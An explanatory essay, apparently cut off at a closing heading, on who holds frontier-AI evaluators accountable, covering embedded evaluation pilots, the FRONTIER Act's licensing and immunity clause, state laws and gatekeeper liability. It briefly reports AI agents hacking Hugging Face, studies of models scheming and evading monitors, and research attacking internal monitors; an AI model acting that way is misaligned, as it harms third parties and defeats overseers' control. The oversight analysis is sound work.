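# Accountability of evaluators who certify frontier AI models as safe to deploy

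## What certifying a frontier model means and to whom a certifier can answer

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Several US laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. The developer, the company that trains the model, also decides whether to deploy it, which can mean releasing it to the public or only using it internally. An evaluator is any person or body outside the developer that tests the model or examines the developer's safety practices. An evaluator becomes a certifier when it signs an approval that other people rely on. Some approvals will be wrong, and the accountability of evaluators concerns who can make the certifier answer for the error, what they have to prove, and what the certifier could lose.

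The subject became pressing in autumn 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and new laws will require signed audits. Also in September, Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit of this kind involves.

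Shipping has had the same underlying problem for more than two centuries. A shipowner hires a classification society, a private body of surveyors, to inspect a hull. Insurers and cargo owners rely on the society's certificate because they can't inspect the ship themselves. If the surveyor misses a crack, the crew may drown. In this three-party problem, one party hires the certifier, a second relies on it, and its errors may injure a third. The shipowner is best placed to punish a careless survey but has little reason to do so, because it wants the certificate quickly and cheaply.

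With frontier models, the third party is much larger. The developer invites the evaluator in, business customers and governments rely on the findings, and people who never used the model could be harmed, such as patients of a hospital that criminals used it to hack. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as professionals who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them. Evaluators can depend on a developer even when it doesn't pay them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, takes no compensation for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but for anything unreleased it still depends on what the developer lets it see.

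### Four things called evaluation

People in the field use "evaluation" for at least four activities, and what a certifier might have to answer for depends on which one it performed.

A capability test measures what a model can do. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long-horizon autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things. An alarming result doesn't settle whether to hold the model back, because good protections may prevent people from misusing the ability.

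A safeguard test checks those protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes a sequence in which the developer first finds out whether a model crosses a danger threshold, then adds safeguards, then tests whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside testers often try to get past the filters, as an attacker would.

A compliance audit examines the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. For a frontier developer, the standard is often its own safety framework, which commits it to thresholds and precautions, so a developer with a weak framework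 can pass a compliance audit even if its model is dangerous.

The signed judgment that a model is safe to deploy comes last. It requires somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no measurement can settle. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A usable certificate would therefore have to name the version, the safeguards in force and the permitted uses, including use inside the company.

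### Who does which in late 2026

METR does the most varied work of the four bodies that come up most often. By September 2026 it had published fifteen model evaluation reports, twelve of them in partnership with developers, going back to GPT-4 in March 2023. The reports mainly cover capability tests. METR also works on safeguards, and lists among its research attacks on the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own internal AI agents.

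METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which set out Anthropic's case about the dangers of its own models, are harder to classify. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Whether a model crossed a threshold is a question for a compliance audit. The agreement that risk was low comes close to a signed judgment of safety, and an outsider could easily mistake it for one. But METR gave it in November, so it can't have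 been a condition of using the models in July. The reviews also differ in depth of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal report alone and called the result relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it redacted nothing.

Apollo Research specialises in scheming, meaning AI models that covertly work against their developers. Its November announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the method, which is to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims under test at OpenAI, including that training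 did not incentivise subversion and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The pilot combines testing of models and safeguards with part of an audit. A verdict on any one claim would be much narrower than a verdict that the model is safe to deploy.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models before release, by agreement with developers. They measure capabilities and probe safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI described the work of the two institutes, METR, Apollo and another firm as an additional layer of validation, which leaves the decision with OpenAI. When the British government founded its institute in 2023, it said the evaluations would not aim to designate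 any system as safe.

So none of the four signs the last kind of judgment. Developers do make it, about their own models, each time they release one.

### The routes of accountability

There are six ways to hold a certifier accountable for a wrong decision. They differ in who can start them and how much that person has to prove.

| Route | Who can start it | What they must prove | What the certifier loses |
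|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the client | The client, usually the developer | The certifier broke a term of the agreement, and the breach caused a loss | Damages, often up to a cap in the contract, and the engagement |
| Damages to victims | Anyone whom the error injured | Usually negligence | Compensation and legal costs, up to all its assets and insurance |
| Loss of licence | The authority that granted the licence | The certifier broke the licence conditions; harm is usually unnecessary | The right to certify |
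| Criminal prosecution | A public prosecutor | A crime, beyond reasonable doubt; for fraud, that the certifier meant to deceive | Fines, and for individuals sometimes their liberty |
| Public investigation | A legislature, government department or accident investigator | Nothing at the start; investigators collect the evidence | Secrecy, time and standing, and the findings may set off another route |
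| Loss of reputation | Anyone with an audience | Nothing formally | Trust, staff, future clients and access |

Of the legal routes, only contracts can yet be examined in much detail, because one evaluator has published its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December, by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides on requests for further access, and may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control, can report how the restrictions affected its conclusions, and takes no payment. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's, the level OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Nearly all the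 published duties protect the developer. OpenAI could presumably complain of a leak, but it seems unlikely to sue over a report that was too favorable, at least until victims had sued OpenAI and it wanted someone to share the damages.

Victims have no contract with the evaluator, so they have to sue in tort, and a small nonprofit might have too few assets to pay what a court awards. Licensing avoids both problems because an authority can act on bad work before anyone is hurt. But METR and Apollo currently work under private agreements and have no licence to lose. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. Criminal law mostly applies to certifiers who lie, and is unlikely to punish honest but careless ones unless a statute makes serious carelessness a crime.

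Public investigation of AI incidents has already begun, though evaluators have so far appeared only as witnesses. On September 30, METR's president addressed a Senate subcommittee about the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). An investigator who can compel documents has a large advantage over others who might judge an evaluator, because the investigator can obtain evidence withheld from the public. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Even if the redactions were reasonable, they prevent ordinary readers from checking whether METR weighed the evidence well.

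Reputation holds evaluators accountable every day, but it puts them under conflicting pressures because they need both the public's trust and developers' goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which four developers shared internal models and non-public information. Each could withdraw silently before approving the disclosure of any of it. METR writes that its dependence on good relationships affected the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". In September, more than a hundred signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked for full editorial control and for openness about the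 terms of each evaluation. This would at least let the public see which pressures an evaluator was under.

### Negligence

Victims who sue will usually allege negligence, which is carelessness that the law makes someone pay for. They have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

The evaluator must have owed these victims a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in their position. An agreement with the developer doesn't automatically create a duty to anyone else. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that a classification society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost when a ship sank after the society's surveyor had allowed it to sail. Three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a light aircraft as fit to fly did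 owe a duty to an injured passenger. A duty is easier to establish for bodily injury than for lost property, but nobody can yet confidently predict how a court would treat the evaluator of an AI model.

Breach means that the evaluator took less care than a reasonably competent evaluator would have. Courts normally judge this by the profession's customs and standards, but frontier model evaluation has few. The Frontier Model Forum says that prescribed standards do not exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers sometimes get days of access where they used to get weeks, through a single usage-capped connection shared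 with other testers. An evaluator who did all the testing possible in four days may still have been careless in certifying the model on that basis.

Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness. If the developer would have released the model whatever the evaluator wrote, the claim fails. It also fails if the harm came from something the evaluator was never asked to examine. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. If that is right, even a careless tester of the final version would not have caused the incident.

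Finally, the victim must have suffered damage of a kind the law recognises. A certifier who recklessly approves a model is not liable in negligence if the model harms no one.

### Steps and results

Under a negligence standard, a certifier is not liable if it did what a competent peer would have done, however badly things turned out. The alternative is strict liability, under which a certifier that passed an unsafe model is liable however careful it was.

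Judging a certifier by the steps it took holds it responsible for something it controls, which is not true of whether a flaw could have been found. But somebody has to decide which steps count, and a certifier can follow every step on a poor list, miss what matters, and have no reason to look further. Whoever judges the steps also needs to see the work, including the parts that a developer has redacted. Judging by results avoids these problems and gives the certifier a reason to look for whatever the checklist left out, but it sometimes punishes bad luck.

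Outcomes also come in slowly. Suppose that two evaluators each examine fifteen models, the number of reports METR has written, and that three of the fifteen are unsafe. The careful evaluator wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time and the careless one 50% of the time, and one wrong approval in ten leads to harm that people notice. For each unsafe model, the chance of a visible failure is 1% for the careful evaluator and 5% for the careless one. The careful evaluator therefore has a clean record with probability 0.99³, about 97%, and the careless one with probability 0.95³, about 86%. These rates are invented, but if the real ones are similar, a few years without visible failures would be very weak evidence about which evaluator to trust.

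An evaluator's results can be judged without waiting for harm. An approval is wrong if the product did not meet the safety standard at the time, whether or not anyone got hurt, and a second evaluator can sometimes discover this by repeating part of the work. Such a backcheck could at least catch an evaluator who reported tests it never ran, but it is less likely to catch an error that both evaluators would make.

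### Four positions

One proposal is for governments to license private evaluators and withdraw the licence from those that do poor work. Another is to make evaluators, or the insurers who cover AI risks, pay when an approval turns out wrong. A third is for a government authority to decide whether a model may be deployed, roughly as drug regulators do for medicines. The most sceptical position is that evaluators should publish their evidence and findings but certify nothing, since nobody can yet support a certificate of safety.

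Much of the disagreement is about incentives. If certifiers go easy on developers because developers choose and pay them, licensing may not be enough to keep them honest. The threat of damages might make certifiers more careful, or it might drive the competent ones out of the work. Advocates of either approach must decide whether following the procedure should excuse a wrong approval. People also disagree about whether any certifier, public or private, can rely on the developer's own staff and data, and whether anyone could trace the harm from a disaster back to the evaluator who passed the model.

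## The case for licensing private evaluators

Advocates of licensing think that governments are too slow and too short of technical staff to regulate frontier AI directly, and they don't trust companies to regulate themselves. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, proposed a third approach. A government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and make companies buy oversight from private regulators it had licensed. These regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper and better ways to achieve the outcome, and would lose their licences if they failed.

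For a frontier model, the required outcome might be that it gives novices no material help in making a pathogen. One evaluator might watch novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model, while another might hire virologists to try to bypass its filters. If someone invented a better test, both evaluators could adopt it the next month. An agency that had written the old test into a regulation would first have to propose a change and take public comments.

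In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, also proposed licensing private bodies to oversee developers, but he would make participation voluntary rather than compulsory, as Clark and Hadfield would. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by other people misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored violations.

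The nonprofit Fathom has taken the idea to state legislatures, calling the evaluators independent verification organisations (IVOs). Philanthropists fund Fathom, which refuses money from corporations, including frontier developers. It presents IVOs as an alternative to both "command and control" regulation and industry self-regulation, and compares them to financial auditors and product safety certifiers. Hadfield supports Fathom's campaign.

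Developers may shop for the most lenient evaluator, as banks could with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Advocates of licensing answer that an evaluator that passes unsafe models to win customers will lose its licence. That works only if the government notices bad evaluators and is willing to shut them down. If the evaluators certified cars, the government could notice bad ones by counting crashes. AI catastrophes are too rare to count, so officials would have to judge the evaluators' work directly. But one reason to use private evaluators is that few officials can do that. Judging a test is easier than inventing one, so the advocates' argument still has some force, but it is weaker for frontier models than for cars.

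### The FRONTIER Act, step by step

The most detailed attempt to turn the idea into law is H.R. 9925, a federal bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. It is still far from passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on July 23, and in September the page listed no further action.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two examinations. A "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, would need an annual compliance audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed IVO. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI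 Security, would license IVOs and write most of the detailed rules.

In the compliance audit, an auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. The auditor doesn't need a licence but must be competent, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the framework, so developers could not pass by writing an empty one.

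IVOs have a harder job, since they must judge whether the precautions are good enough. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one of several ways, such as a cyberattack or a model evading human control. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh this risk. An IVO would therefore have to estimate a model's benefits, perhaps including new medicines, and weigh them against a small chance of mass death. Evaluators don't currently do anything like this. Two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions from the same tests, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

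To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. This part of the bill follows Clark and Hadfield most closely, because each IVO proposes its own methods and promises to keep them up to date.

The IVO would then report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A senior IVO official would certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work complied with the regulations. The official would be vouching for the report, which may be very critical of the developer.

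The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO then has seven more to sign an opinion on whether those actions are adequate. This second signature matters more than the first because it would be close to the signed judgment of safety that METR, Apollo and the government institutes do not currently give. But the IVO would give its opinion every six months, on the developer's precautions as a whole, and the developer could deploy a model without a favourable one.

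Models can change a great deal in six months. If an IVO determined that an earlier favourable finding no longer held because of new information, new capabilities or changes to the model, it would have seven days to report this. The same deadline would apply if its recommendations had become inadequate or if something the developer told the government was no longer true. This rule partly solves the problem of stale certificates, but the seven days start only when the IVO makes its determination, so an IVO could avoid triggering the deadline by not reassessing the model.

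An IVO that determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary, but not the IVO, could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic co-sponsor, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Developers who disobeyed an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

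### How an IVO would lose its licence

The grounds on which the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence include submitting a misleading plan, seriously departing from the plan, losing its independence, falling behind the technology and neglecting its duties.

The remaining ground for revocation is much stricter. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, even if nobody was hurt. To keep its licence, it would have to prove that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, that the failure occurred because the developer did not make them, and that its own work was not deficient.

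An IVO is strictly liable for wrong approvals, with its licence at stake instead of money. Suppose that an IVO reports that a model's biological safeguards are too weak and recommends a second filter, but the developer never installs one and somebody gets past the safeguards. The IVO keeps its licence. If it had judged the first filter good enough, it would lose the licence, even if every competent evaluator in the country would have made the same mistake.

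A rule this harsh may not work as its drafters hope. It gives IVOs a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of, since they might later escape revocation if the developer skipped a fix they had recommended. It could also make the Under Secretary reluctant to find that a verified model fell short, because that finding is what makes revocation compulsory, even for a careful IVO that made one honest error.

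The temptation would be greatest if IVOs were scarce. If there were three IVOs for five very large developers, closing one might leave some developers with nobody to assess them. The bill's drafters seem to expect scarcity. The duty to retain an IVO begins only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, would report every year on how many IVOs there were and what kept others out.

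The bill provides for extra assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, which would at least let the Under Secretary catch bad work without waiting for a disaster. But nothing requires the Under Secretary to order any, and an IVO that expected none would have little to fear from them.

The bill would bar an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting anything material in its reports, but wouldn't fine it for doing so. The civil penalties for breaching the assessment rules, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply only to developers. An IVO that lied would lose its licence, and its staff might go to prison, since knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is already a crime.

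### The immunity clause

Section 5(q) protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits under federal and state law over any loss resulting from, or relating to, a catastrophic risk that materialises in a model they assessed. An IVO only needs to have held a licence when it made the assessment, so it would keep its protection for that work even if the Under Secretary later revoked the licence. The wording also seems broad enough to cover claims by developers, so a developer that had to pay damages to victims probably could not make its IVO pay a share.

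The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. Injured people, or the representatives of those who died, could sue in federal court. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects manufacturers and distributors of vaccines and other products for health emergencies. That definition requires the defendant to have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that did sloppy work because it was short of staff would not meet this definition.

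Victims would also have trouble getting the evidence they need. They would have to provide clear and convincing proof, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. Most of the evidence of what the IVO knew will be in its own files, but victims could not demand those until the IVO had a chance to seek dismissal and the court ruled on its request. The public would get a redacted report, and the bill exempts the government's copy from freedom of information requests.

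Finally, an IVO cannot have committed willful misconduct, as a matter of law, if it acted consistently with its obligations under section 5 and all applicable regulations, guidelines and recommendations. An IVO that lied in a report or hid a known danger could not use this defence, because section 5 forbids knowing misrepresentations and omissions. The defence would probably matter most as a way to end cases early, because a judge who was satisfied that the IVO had followed the rules would not need to ask what it intended. How much the defence would excuse depends on how thorough the rules are, and the Under Secretary hasn't written them yet.

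The immunity would produce some odd results. Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack that destroys $3 billion of property and injures nobody. The owners could recover nothing from the IVO, even if it had knowingly falsified its report, because the exception covers only death and physical injury. But an incident that injured 40 people and did little other damage seems to fall below the threshold for a catastrophe, so ordinary negligence law would apply, and the IVO would be more exposed to liability than after the larger disaster. The compliance auditor, who has the easier job, would get no immunity.

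Trahan's office covers licensing, access, referrals and penalties in its summary of section 5 but does not mention the immunity. The usual argument for protecting certifiers is that competent ones would otherwise refuse the work. A catastrophe, as the bill defines it, could mean a billion dollars in damages, far more than most evaluators could pay or insure against. The organisations most willing to take that risk might be those with the least to lose. Victims, the argument goes, would lose little if they could not sue a small nonprofit, since they could still sue the developer, which has far more money.

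This is a reasonable argument for some protection, but the clause goes much further than the argument justifies. Congress could cap damages, or protect IVOs from claims of ordinary negligence while leaving them liable for gross negligence, which is where Ball drew the line for developers. The PREP Act has a companion fund that compensates people seriously injured by covered products. Trahan's office lists nothing similar for the victims of an AI catastrophe.

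Critics of giving up liability in exchange for oversight include Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants AI companies to pay for the harm they cause. The objection most relevant to licensing is that immunity would block lawsuits, the only remedy victims can pursue on their own. Accountability would then depend almost entirely on the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. If that official were overworked or too close to the industry, an injured person would have no other way to hold a careless IVO accountable.

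### What the states have enacted

While Congress considers the bill, several states have passed parts of the scheme. Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. California will approve and register auditors but does not require anyone to hire them.

Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The House voted 110 to 0 for the bill, and the Senate voted 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

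Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits begin in 2028 for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the developer has published an adequate framework, followed it, and reported honestly on its models. The rules on financial interests and fees are worded almost identically to those for the federal compliance audit. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which nobody has yet agreed on for frontier AI.

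The auditor delivers its report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Even on request, these offices get only a redacted version. The developer makes the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets and public safety, so state officials might never read the passages that worried the auditor most. A federal IVO would instead send its report directly to the Under Secretary, and would have to provide the unredacted version and supporting materials on request.

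Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the act sets no penalty for an auditor who does bad work and creates no new right to sue. It preserves existing rights and remedies, so people who were harmed could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against the auditor, though duty and causation would be hard to prove.

California's SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators replaced that text with a plan for the Attorney General to designate private bodies that would certify AI models. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence. This came close to immunity for certified developers, because they would win by proving that the model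 was certified when the injury happened.

A later version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Victims could then have won by proving carelessness, which plaintiffs in negligence cases have to prove anyway, so the change removed most of the certificate's legal value.

The act that became law on September 9, 2026, contains neither. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court can still find that the developer was careless.

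By 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. The grounds it must consider include misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. It must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help shape the criteria for their own examiners. The final act has neither the compulsion that Clark and Hadfield wanted nor the legal reward that Ball wanted. Nobody has to hire an IVO, and developers' main reason to do so may be that customers or insurers ask for it.

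A companion act, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with California law must first join a public register. METR's capability tests probably wouldn't count as such audits. Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the register after giving them a chance to respond or fix the problem. Accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their profession's standards, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

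The drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that legislators weakened one of the act's main protections. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final act only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and immediately apply to the developer. The act still bars audit firms from assigning anyone who, within the previous 12 months, worked for the developer in a role with material responsibility for what the firm is auditing. The dropped ban was probably the more important rule, since few people can evaluate frontier models and developers are among their most likely future employers.

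Connecticut's legislature chose a pilot in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs and companies decide whether to have their systems verified. Fathom describes the reward for verification as "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, which is closer to Ball's incentive than anything left in California's act. A research institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. The pilot could provide some evidence on whether developers will accept verification in exchange for a modest legal advantage.

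Virginia has so far only ordered a study. As introduced, the bill summarised in VPAP's *SB384* (2026) would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) instead asked that commission to report by November 1, 2026, on whether such a framework was feasible, and to consider whether there are measurable ways to determine how risky an AI model is. The case for licensing depends heavily on the answer to that second question, since a state that can't measure the outcome it wants will struggle to tell which evaluators achieve it.

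### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union relies on outside evaluators without licensing them. Developers can use its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

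A developer can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help more of them get started.

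Developers that sign the Code also give some outside evaluators free access to their models for independent research after release, and promise not to retaliate against them for testing and publishing in good faith. The American immunity clause, by contrast, mainly protects evaluators from claims by victims. The Code does not license evaluators, so they cannot lose a licence for poor work. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, and answers to the EU's AI Office for that decision.

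| Measure | Who must be audited | Independence rules | Sanctions on the evaluator | Legal effect of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Large frontier developers, every year | No financial interest on either side; fee cannot depend on the result | None in the bill; ordinary lawsuits remain possible | None stated |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Very large frontier developers, with reports at least every six months | IVO must show independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding | Loss of licence; immunity from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes | None stated |
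| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No financial interest on either side; fee cannot depend on the result | None in the act; ordinary lawsuits remain possible | None stated |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | No dependence on the audited company or control by it; fee cannot depend on the result | Suspension or loss of designation | Relevant evidence in a lawsuit, but not conclusive |
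| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | No interest that impairs objectivity; no auditing one's own work; no job-seeking during the audit | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General | None stated |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' most advanced models, with two exceptions | Evaluator must be independent and qualified | None in the Code | None; the developer still decides |

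The federal bill could undo some of the state laws. Trahan's office says section 9 would stop states from imposing their own requirements for third-party audits of catastrophic risk, and names Illinois's SB 315 as a target. The federal compliance audit would replace the Illinois one, and victims could still sue its auditor. But they could almost never sue the IVO, whose judgment that a developer's precautions were adequate would matter far more to their safety.

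## The case for making evaluators or insurers pay for wrong approvals

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that wrongly approved a model could lose its licence but would hardly ever have to compensate the victims. Some scholars who study financial certifiers would make those certifiers pay. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called this gatekeeper liability. It applies to private parties who could have stopped someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. A company can't easily sell shares if no accountant will sign its accounts, so the law can deter fraud by punishing accountants who sign false ones.

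Making evaluators or insurers pay for wrong approvals is only worth the trouble if punishing the main wrongdoer isn't enough. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, a 2001 paper by the law professor Frank Partnoy, gives several reasons why it might not be. The wrong may be hard to detect, the company may have too few assets to pay the penalty, or its managers may profit personally while the shareholders bear the cost. Frontier developers could have all of these problems. An executive might gain a great deal by releasing a model before a rival does, and no developer could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

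The gatekeeper must also be able to find the problem at a reasonable cost and stop the wrongdoer from going ahead without its approval. Evaluators in 2026 mostly fail this last condition, because a developer can release a model whatever the evaluator reports. The FRONTIER Act would not change that. Liability might still make evaluators' reports more accurate, but it can't give evaluators the power to block a release.

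Partnoy argues that a certifier may find it profitable to sacrifice its reputation. This was a reply to the many scholars who used to think that liability was unnecessary because certifiers depend on their reputations. Suppose a bank can earn a $5 fee by telling buyers that a security worth $25 is worth $50. If the buyers find out, they will trust the bank less, but the bank still gains if it expects to lose less than $5 in future fees. If they never find out, it loses no future fees. After the energy company Enron collapsed, John Coffee's *Understanding Enron* called the affair a "gatekeeper failure" by the auditors, analysts and lawyers who had vouched for the company. Reputation probably protects the public even less in frontier AI, where a careless evaluator could easily go years without a visible failure.

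### Negligence or strict liability

Partnoy and Coffee both favour strict liability for auditors, with a limit on how much they pay. Partnoy thinks courts are bad at judging whether a gatekeeper took enough care, especially when the work is complex. He also thinks gatekeepers spend money on looking careful. For example, American lawyers and accountants wrote the minimum procedures for their own legal defence, then worked through about fifty steps on each share offering whether or not they thought the steps were useful.

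Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the certifier was careless, so they would not need to see its files. The main objection comes from Kraakman, who argued that strict liability deters too much. Certifiers would have to pay for frauds that nobody could have discovered, and some might give up the work, though how many would is an empirical question.

Partnoy and Coffee hoped to avoid this by limiting the damages. Partnoy would have each gatekeeper agree in advance to pay a percentage of whatever its client had to pay, perhaps 10%, with a legal minimum of perhaps 1% to 5%. Coffee would cap the gatekeeper's liability at a multiple, such as ten times, of its highest recent annual revenue from the client. In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2004) objected that Coffee's cap does not depend on the size of the harm. An auditor would face the same cap for a $100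 fraud as for a $100 million one, so it would take too little care over the larger one.

Neither formula suits today's AI evaluators. METR and Transluce take no payment for their assessments, so ten times their revenue from a developer is zero. Under Partnoy's formula, a 5% share of $1 billion in damages is $50 million, which could easily bankrupt a small nonprofit. A contract could also defeat either scheme. Partnoy found that the banks that sell new shares routinely make the issuing company promise to reimburse them if investors sue. An evaluator with such a promise from a developer would lose little money over a wrong approval unless the developer went bankrupt.

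### Whom a certifier owes care

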